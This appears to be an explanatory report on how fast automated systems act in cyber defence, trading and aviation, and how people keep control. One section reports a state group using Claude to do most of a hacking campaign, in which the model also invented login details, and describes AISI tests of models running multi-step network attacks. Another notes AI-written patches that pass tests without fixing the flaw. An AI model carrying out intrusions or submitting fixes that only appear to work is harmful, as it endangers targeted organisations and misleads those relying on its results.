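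Google's security firm Mandiant, another vendor, has also found that criminals are moving faster, though by a different measure. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then hand over access to others, who may encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the drop reflects better preparation and not necessarily a faster move to another machine. Neither company's figures independently confirm the other's, but both suggest that defenders often have minutes or less.

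Other intruders stay hidden for much longer. Mandiant found that the median time to discover an intrusion rose from 11 to 14 days, largely because of long-term espionage and North Koreans who got jobs under false identities. Defenders have plenty of time to stop such intruders, but only if they detect them.

To keep a fast intruder on one machine, defenders have to respond within roughly the breakout time. Suppose a monitor raises an alert after one minute, the alert waits 15 minutes in a queue, an analyst investigates for ten and disconnecting the machine takes one. The total is 27 minutes, only two minutes less than the average breakout time. The queue can easily grow, because attacks are rare and most alerts are therefore false alarms. If a network raises 1,000 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to investigate, seven analysts have to be on duty at all times to keep up.

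### Flaws exploited before anyone fixes them

Many intrusions begin with a flaw in software. In the American telecoms company Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way in. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that this was a first in the study's 19-year history. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) puts the share that began with a flaw at 31 per cent of breaches.

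Software makers fix flaws by releasing patches, which users then have to install. In 2018, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's latest estimate is minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), which means that attackers exploit a flaw, on average, a week before there is a patch. The average can include only flaws that somebody exploited, so it doesn't mean that attackers use every flaw this quickly.

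Organisations have meanwhile become slower at installing patches. *Security Stagflation*, by the American non-profit CIS, reports from Verizon's data that the time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. CIS calls this figure a mean, while Tenable calls it a median. The typical organisation also had about 50 per cent more critical flaws to fix than the year before. Organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the American government's list of those that attackers are known to use, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

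| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, average (CrowdStrike) | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes (2025) |
| Handover between criminal groups, median (Mandiant) | More than 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) |
| From patch to first exploitation, average (Mandiant) | 63 days (2018) | Minus 7 days |
| Time to fix a flaw completely (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |

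The last two rows suggest that a flaw may be open to attack for about seven weeks. This is a rough estimate because the figures cover different flaws and organisations.

### What AI has changed

The best-known case of an AI system carrying out most of an attack is a spying campaign that the American AI company Anthropic described in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

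At the attack's peak, Claude often made several requests a second. A person can make only about one simple two-button choice a second, so nobody could have reviewed the requests as they happened. After noticing the activity, Anthropic took about ten days to work out its full extent. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, which slowed the attackers down because people had to check its results. This account is based on Anthropic's own records.

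The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on security tasks in controlled conditions. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the length of task that models could complete at this rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. AISI's estimate in November 2025 was a doubling every eight months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

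The tests can no longer measure the strongest models precisely. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them. Experts timed little more than a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. AISI also limited how much text a model could process per task, which kept the results comparable but made the models look weaker than they are.

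AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to one machine. The results show that a model can link many steps together, but the tests did not measure whether it could do so before a defender disconnected it.

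AI is probably not the main reason defenders are falling behind on security flaws. Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploitation, although they expect new models to make it worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Their report also draws on Anthropic's records of 793 people or groups it had flagged for misusing its models. In Passwork's (2026) summary of the finding, AI is spreading known techniques more widely rather than inventing new ones. If so, existing defences should still work against many AI-assisted attacks, provided they act quickly enough and can handle the volume.

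### Blocking, isolating and revoking access

A firewall or security program can block traffic or software within milliseconds if it matches a known threat. Like the content filters in the worm simulations, it can only block what it recognises. CrowdStrike reports that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malicious software, because intruders logged in with valid accounts and used approved tools. A program that blocked all such activity would also block employees.

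When blocking fails, defenders can isolate the machine. Within seconds, security software on the machine cuts every connection except the one to the security team. If the monitor detects the intruder within a minute and isolates the machine without waiting for a person, the response comes well before the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but it can still be too late for the 27-second breakout.

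The harm from isolating a machine by mistake depends on the machine. An employee whose laptop goes offline may lose an hour of work, while a hospital that loses its patient records server may have to turn people away. A sensible compromise is to isolate ordinary computers automatically and ask a person before isolating critical servers. Intruders most want to reach those servers, so defenders should try to stop them on an ordinary computer first.

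Isolating one machine does little if the intruder has a stolen password that works on others. Defenders then have to revoke the credentials, meaning the passwords and digital passes that prove who someone is. A program can disable an account in seconds, but a pass the intruder already has may keep working until it expires. Passes for Microsoft's cloud services last 60 to 90 minutes by default, and those on an ordinary Windows network last ten hours. After the account is disabled, an intruder with an hour-long pass could stay connected for twice the average breakout time. Some newer services check for revoked accounts while a pass is still valid, which can cut the delay to 15 minutes or less.

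All these times start when something triggers the response. They measure how fast the equipment can act, but not how often it detects a real intruder or cuts off an innocent user.

### Finding flaws and writing patches

Defenders can also look for flaws before attackers find them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a contest for automatic systems that find and fix flaws in widely used software. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

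Between them, the systems found 54 of the flaws, or 86 per cent, and patched 43, or 68 per cent. They submitted patches after an average of 45 minutes and cost about 152 dollars per task. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent of the flaws and patched 25 per cent. The totals for the final combine the work of all seven systems, so an organisation using just one should expect to find and patch fewer flaws.

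Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the systems' code and results and found that reliability explained most of the difference between the teams' scores. Testing one large program took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Many of the flaws were fairly easy to find. Fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63 flaws in the researchers' own tests. AI helped most when an input had to follow complicated rules, or when the system knew which part of the code had just changed.

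Many of the patches were wrong even though they passed every automatic test. Among the patches that passed, 38 to 46 per cent were wrong for two simpler AI tools that the researchers tried on the same flaws, compared with 16 to 21 per cent for two of the contest's more accurate systems. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could repeat. Others broke something else, such as the colours at the edges of an image.

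If a company accepted 100 patches from one of the more accurate systems, it could therefore expect about 16 to 21 bad ones, and its tests would not show which they were, so people have to check the patches. Zhang and colleagues spent a person-week checking the patches from each simpler tool, 53 from one and 57 from the other. With a 40-hour week, that is 42 to 45 minutes per patch, about as long as the contest systems took to submit one. Stronger AI models have appeared since the contest and may make fewer mistakes, but this still needs to be shown.

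The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Each discovery gives the people who maintain the software another report to handle. According to CIS, some programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws have closed because of a backlog of reports, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. AI can help sort the reports, but not yet reliably. In the contest, two systems that relied on an AI model to judge whether reports were genuine got 10 and 9 out of 13 right.

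### Why patches take weeks to install

Writing patches faster does little for a company that hasn't installed the ones it already has. When the Slammer worm struck, a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for about six months. In the Code Red outbreak, fixing the flaw on most of the infected machines took 16 days, and thousands still had it six weeks later.

A computer can install a patch in minutes, but an organisation first has to know which of its machines need it. Axios gives this as one reason patching is slow. Many companies have no complete list of the software they run, and a flaw may be in a component inside another product. They also have to test whether the patch breaks anything and find a time to restart each system. These problems are worse in health care, where equipment may be in constant use. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official at the American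 health research agency ARPA-H as saying the sector takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

Installing every patch automatically as soon as it appears often makes sense for web browsers and phones. For critical systems, a delay also protects against bad updates, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. A common compromise is to update a few machines first, watch them for a day and then update the rest. If that takes three days in all, most of the typical 43-day delay must come from something other than careful testing.

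Even installing a patch instantly can't stop an attack that comes before the patch exists. Until the patch is in place, defenders have to block the traffic that would exploit the flaw and isolate any machine an intruder reaches. They can also divide a network into sections with few connections between them, which slows an intruder and gives the other defences more time to work.

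## What happens when the automatic response is wrong?

An automatic response that is fast enough to prevent harm can also cause harm before anyone can step in. As a rough guide,

damage = rate of harm × time taken to stop it.

In five well-documented failures since 2010, the systems did harm within seconds or minutes, and people usually needed much longer to stop them.

| Failure | Faulty assumption | How long it took to stop | Loss |
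|---|---|---|---|
| US flash crash, 2010 | A selling program could safely ignore the price | An automatic pause after about 4½ minutes of steep falls | 862 billion dollars of share value, most of it soon recovered |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | All eight servers had the new software | 45 minutes | More than 460 million dollars |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots would respond within about four seconds | Grounded 4½ months after the first crash | 346 lives |
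| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | A program received 21 inputs, when it received 20 | 78 minutes to withdraw, ten days to restore 99 per cent of computers | About 8.5 million computers crashed |
| Amazon cloud outage, 2025 | A check made before an update would still be valid at the end | 2 hours 37 minutes for the first fault, 14½ hours for most services | Disruption to many online services |

### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

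The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. The MCAS on an American military tanker aircraft uses two sensors.

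On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigator, after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it again with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

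On 10 March 2019, the sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines flight disagreed by 59 degrees. The crew used the correct switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft still tended to pitch nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back hard on the controls. Flight data suggest that they had reconnected the motor by about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

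Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would easily recognise the fault and respond at once. CBS News puts the assumed response time at about four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, about this and later gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser without repeating the assessment, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

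Boeing's simulator tests also left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. The real crews faced a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average even with a signal to take control, while the 737 crews first had to work out that an automatic system was causing the problem.

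After the first crash, the FAA projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's lifetime if the fault wasn't corrected. It let the aircraft keep flying on the assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully within 10 seconds, according to the congressional hearing covered in AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Crews could stop MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash, the pilots disconnected the motor after several activations and landed safely. The next crew had the same fault but did not disconnect the motor, and the aircraft crashed.

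Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. The flight recordings support these changes, because the sensors disagreed by far more than 5.5 degrees on both flights, and the Lion Air crew had overcome many single activations before they lost control.

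Extra sensors help only if they fail independently. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on an Airbus A321 from Bilbao to Munich froze at nearly the same angle. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. Checking the angle against the aircraft's speed and weight would help. A different kind of measurement would also have helped at Milford Haven.

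### Knight Capital's unlimited orders

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It needed new software for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was launching on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the American stock market regulator, explains how the installation went wrong. From 27 July, Knight installed the software on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

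The servers split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, the server kept sending smaller orders even after the customers' orders were complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it didn't want and had sold another 3.15 billion dollars' worth that it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than 460 million dollars.

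From about 8:01 that morning, a system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and could have warned them of the problem, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then tried removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, but the earlier version still contained Power Peg, so those servers began running it too.

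Installing the software in stages didn't help either, because the orders that used the new function didn't arrive until 1 August. A gradual rollout reveals a fault only if the early stages use the faulty part.

An automatic limit would have worked much better. Knight had set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but no program enforced it. On average, the position grew by

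(3.5 billion + 3.15 billion) / 2,700 s ≈ 2.5 million dollars a second,

so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders after about a second. Knight used the account for other trades too, and so low a limit might have interrupted normal business. But even a limit of 200 million dollars would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about 14 million dollars.

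Knight had lost nearly 7.5 million dollars in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could send wrong orders. American rules already required brokers to have automatic limits, and Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the first case the SEC brought under those rules (SEC (2013)).

### Trading programs that fed each other

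Unlike Knight's failure, which came from a fault in one company's software, the flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved programs that worked as their owners intended but drove each other's trading. US share indices were already down about 4 per cent that day, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the American futures and stock market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. At 2:32 pm, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

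The investor's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. The sale took 20 minutes. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mix of manual trading and programs that also took account of price.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their total holdings barely changed. This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster.

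A simple model shows how such a loop can run away. Suppose the program sells s contracts in a minute, each of them changes hands m times including the first sale, and other trading adds a volume of V. In the next minute the program sells

0.09 × (V + ms).

If m is 5, the program eventually sells about 1.8 times as much as it would if its own sales had no effect on volume. If m is more than about 11, its sales grow every minute. The model leaves out price, as the program did, but real buyers and sellers respond to price, and their responses would change V and m.

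Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the price of the E-mini fell more than 5 per cent. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many firms had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too sharply. Each firm was protecting itself, much as generators did in the Iberian blackout, but their combined withdrawal left few buyers. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Over about 20 minutes, US shares lost 862 billion dollars in value, according to Bloomberg data in ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010).

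When prices moved sharply, a safeguard at the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading there to give buyers time to come in, while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this difference in rules made the fall worse. A pause on one exchange can send orders to another with fewer buyers.

The evidence for the five-second pause is stronger. In their slides, the SEC and CFTC (2010) say prices began to rebound at the pause. The large investor's program kept selling until 2:51, so the end of its sale can't explain the recovery. It sold its last 40,000 contracts while prices were rising, at around 7,000 a minute, up from about 2,700 before the pause. The pause therefore probably broke the loop. But this is a single event, and many smaller crashes have reversed without a pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*,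 an advisory committee to the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

### A faulty update on millions of computers

A security program needs deep access to a computer to stop an attack, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's program runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. The company regularly sends it files that describe new methods of attack.

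One of these files caused the outage of 19 July 2024, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how. The definition of one type of check listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The new file required a particular value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tool for checking files before release relied on the same wrong definition and passed the new file.

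CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, or around 110,000 a minute. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports.

Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file, so someone had to start each computer in a special mode and delete the bad file. If that took 15 minutes per computer, repairing 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours of work. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent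 by 29 July.

CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups, and withdraws it if problems appear. This would very probably have limited the July outage, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. If the first group had included one in a thousand of the affected computers, about 8,500 would have crashed. CrowdStrike published its analysis within three weeks of the outage, too soon to show whether the new procedure had caught any other faults.

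The delay also leaves a security company's customers exposed. If CrowdStrike waited an hour after each of three stages, the last customers would have no protection against a new attack for three hours, and criminal intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second computer. Longer waits therefore make more sense for routine updates than for updates that respond to an attack already under way.

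Automatic reversal also needs a way to reach a computer that won't start. Microsoft has since added a recovery feature to Windows that lets such a computer connect to the internet and download a repair. The feature runs outside the normal system, so it can still work when that system crashes.

### How Amazon's automation blocked its own repair

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disabled some of the tools that engineers needed to fix it. The fault began in the system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. A program called the Planner regularly made a new list of the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these lists, so that updates could continue if one copy failed.

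AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans that were much older than its own, including the one now in use.

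At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, the main address record for DynamoDB in northern Virginia became empty. Deleting the plan in use also prevented every Enactor from applying another, so the automation could not repair the fault. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes, restored some essential internal tools by 1:15 a.m., and restored all the address information by 2:25 a.m.

More failures followed when the database returned. AWS manages its physical servers through leases that have to be renewed regularly, and many had expired during the outage. The system tried to renew them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue. Suppose 60,000 requests are waiting, the system handles 100 a second, and each request times out after five minutes. A new request would have to wait ten minutes, so it would time out before the system reached it, and retrying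 it would make the queue longer.

Engineers tried several other remedies before they began, at 4:14, to limit new requests and restart some of the machines that managed the leases. This emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. The recovery is good evidence for limiting incoming work while a system recovers.

The third failure came from a safety check on load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines. The check tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines repeatedly failed the test, were taken out of service and then returned. This overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic response that took whole groups of working machines out of service. AWS's monitors detected the problem at 6:52. Engineers switched off the automatic response at 9:36, and the connection errors stopped. Most services were working normally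 by 2:20 that afternoon, but AWS did not finish repairing some customers' data-analysis systems until 4:05 the next morning.

AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove in this way. Simple arithmetic shows why a limit helps. If machines run at a share u of their full capacity, the rest can take over only if the share removed is less than

1 − u.

If ten machines are each running at 70 per cent of capacity, removing two raises the load on the other eight to 87.5 per cent. Removing four would leave the other six with more work than they could handle. A limit on removals keeps some faulty machines in use when a large failure is real, but a few errors may be better than overloading every machine that still works.

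AWS also switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the conflict between Enactors. Programs can avoid this kind of conflict by checking a plan's age at the moment they apply it and by not deleting any plan still in use.

### Provoking a response on purpose

An opponent who knows what triggers an automatic response can trigger it deliberately. A thief might set off a fire alarm because it unlocks the doors. Many organisations lock an account for half an hour after five wrong passwords, which stops intruders from guessing but also lets anyone lock out an employee. To keep 1,000 accounts locked all day, an attacker needs

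1,000 × 5 × 48 = 240,000 wrong passwords a day,

or about three a second, which one laptop can easily send. An attacker can also forge the sender's address on some kinds of internet traffic, so that a program which blocks suspicious addresses cuts off a customer or supplier.

Traders can do something similar to each other's programs. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. His large sell orders made other traders believe that many people wanted to sell. American authorities said he had contributed to the conditions behind the flash crash, although how much his orders mattered is disputed.

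Defenders can make an automatic response less rewarding to provoke by choosing a milder one. Slowing down repeated password attempts, for example, hinders guessing without locking the employee out. Before a more disruptive response, such as blocking an address, defenders can require evidence that is hard to forge, like a completed two-way connection. Limiting the number of automatic blocks reduces the harm an attacker can cause, but the attacker may use up the limit with decoys before the real attack. The system should therefore alert a person when it reaches the limit.

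### Harm done and harm prevented

Airbags are one of the few automatic responses with estimates of both the lives they save and the deaths they cause. The American road safety regulator estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. It also attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. The periods differ and the number of lives saved comes from a statistical model, but airbags have saved roughly a hundred times as many people as they have killed.

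The airbag figures also support limiting how strongly a system responds. Nearly 90 per cent of those deaths were in vehicles made before 1998, when manufacturers began to fit less powerful airbags. Part of the improvement probably came from other changes, such as more children riding in the back seat.

No similar comparison is possible for CrowdStrike, because a count of the attacks its program blocked would not show how many would have succeeded without it or how much harm they would have done. There is also no count of accidents MCAS prevented to compare with the 346 deaths. The speed of Knight's servers and the investor's selling program saved time or money but did not prevent accidents, because neither was a protective system.

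AWS could hardly go back to updating address records by hand. DynamoDB alone uses hundreds of thousands of them in each region, and they have to change whenever machines fail or AWS adds capacity. AWS therefore planned to turn the automation back on after correcting the fault and adding protection against incorrect plans.

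## Which decisions can people keep when time is short?

Amazon's engineers can't approve every address update, but they decide which rules the program follows and when to switch it off. People can stay responsible for events they can't follow by deciding in advance how a machine will respond, by slowing the process until a person can keep up, or by letting machines act first and keeping the slower decisions for themselves. Each approach divides the work between people and machines differently, and researchers have studied such divisions since the 1950s.

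### Dividing the work

In a 1951 study of air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, generalising from examples and using judgement. They thought machines were better at working fast, applying force precisely, repeating tasks, calculating, storing information briefly and doing many things at once. Parts of the list are out of date. For example, sensors now detect much fainter signals than people can. The list also assumes that each task is done entirely by people or entirely by machines.

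Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a scale with ten levels in 1978. In its best-known version, the levels are roughly these:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
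| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without involving the person at all |

At level 5, a human is in the loop and must approve each action, so nothing happens if that person is asleep. At level 6, a human is on the loop, watching and able to intervene, but the computer acts even if that person is asleep.

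A single level of automation can't describe a system that finds problems automatically but leaves the response to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level. A refinery alarm automates the first two stages, while an airbag automates all four.

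### What more automation gains and costs

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a higher level or a later stage as more automation. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure always rose with more automation, −1 if it always fell and 0 if there was no trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
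|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help in routine work and to leave people worse at taking over, as Bainbridge had argued. The loss seemed greatest when the computer began to choose the action as well as analyse the information. Six experiments compared automation with and without this step, using tau to measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure, though the second figure is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments measured it. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

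Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They did not find the trade-off in their own study of professional nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. Christopher Wickens, who worked on both the four stages and the 2014 analysis, replied with colleagues that this study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he had defended the trade-off as a guide for designers. Research on cars is also unsettled, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload as mixed.

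The recommendation is sensible for a plant operator who has half an hour, but it can't help when there is less than a second to respond, because nobody could choose the action in time.

### Deciding in advance how an aircraft will save itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose their bearings, concentrate too hard on a target or faint during a tight turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. A pilot who faints is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

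A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had six warning systems over the years, and the accident rate did not change. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) blamed false alarms, which led pilots to ignore the warnings or switch them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, flies the recovery itself. It repeats four steps throughout the flight:

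1. Find the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors.
2. Use a stored map to draw a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. Calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now.
4. If that path touches the profile, start the recovery.

The aircraft then rolls upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until it is clear of the ground, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the American base where pilots tested the system.

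The height an aircraft loses while pulling up from a dive is roughly

h = v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g),

where v is its speed, γ the angle of the dive, n the pull in multiples of gravity and g 9.8 metres per second squared. At 200 metres a second and 5 g, the aircraft loses about 35 metres from a 15-degree dive and 300 metres from a 45-degree one, not counting the time it takes to roll upright. A recovery that always began at the same height would be much too early in the shallow dive or too late in the steep one.

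Pulling up earlier would leave more room for error, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. To find out how long the system should wait, test pilots dived towards the ground at many angles and pulled up when they felt uncomfortable. They did not want to get within about 1.5 seconds of impact. The designers therefore made the system act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. People need about 0.55 seconds just to choose between two buttons, so a pilot who hasn't reacted by then is probably too late. A pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so already, so the system rarely overrules a deliberate decision.

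Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the designers' priorities in order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. This order makes sense because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more recklessly. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accident that had happened before, so some would still happen.

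The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s in 2022, plus three F-22s, which use a simpler version that acts at a preset height. Lockheed Martin counts only one of the F-22s as a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. These counts are better evidence than most figures for accidents prevented, because flight data show where the aircraft was heading. Somebody still has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered without the system.

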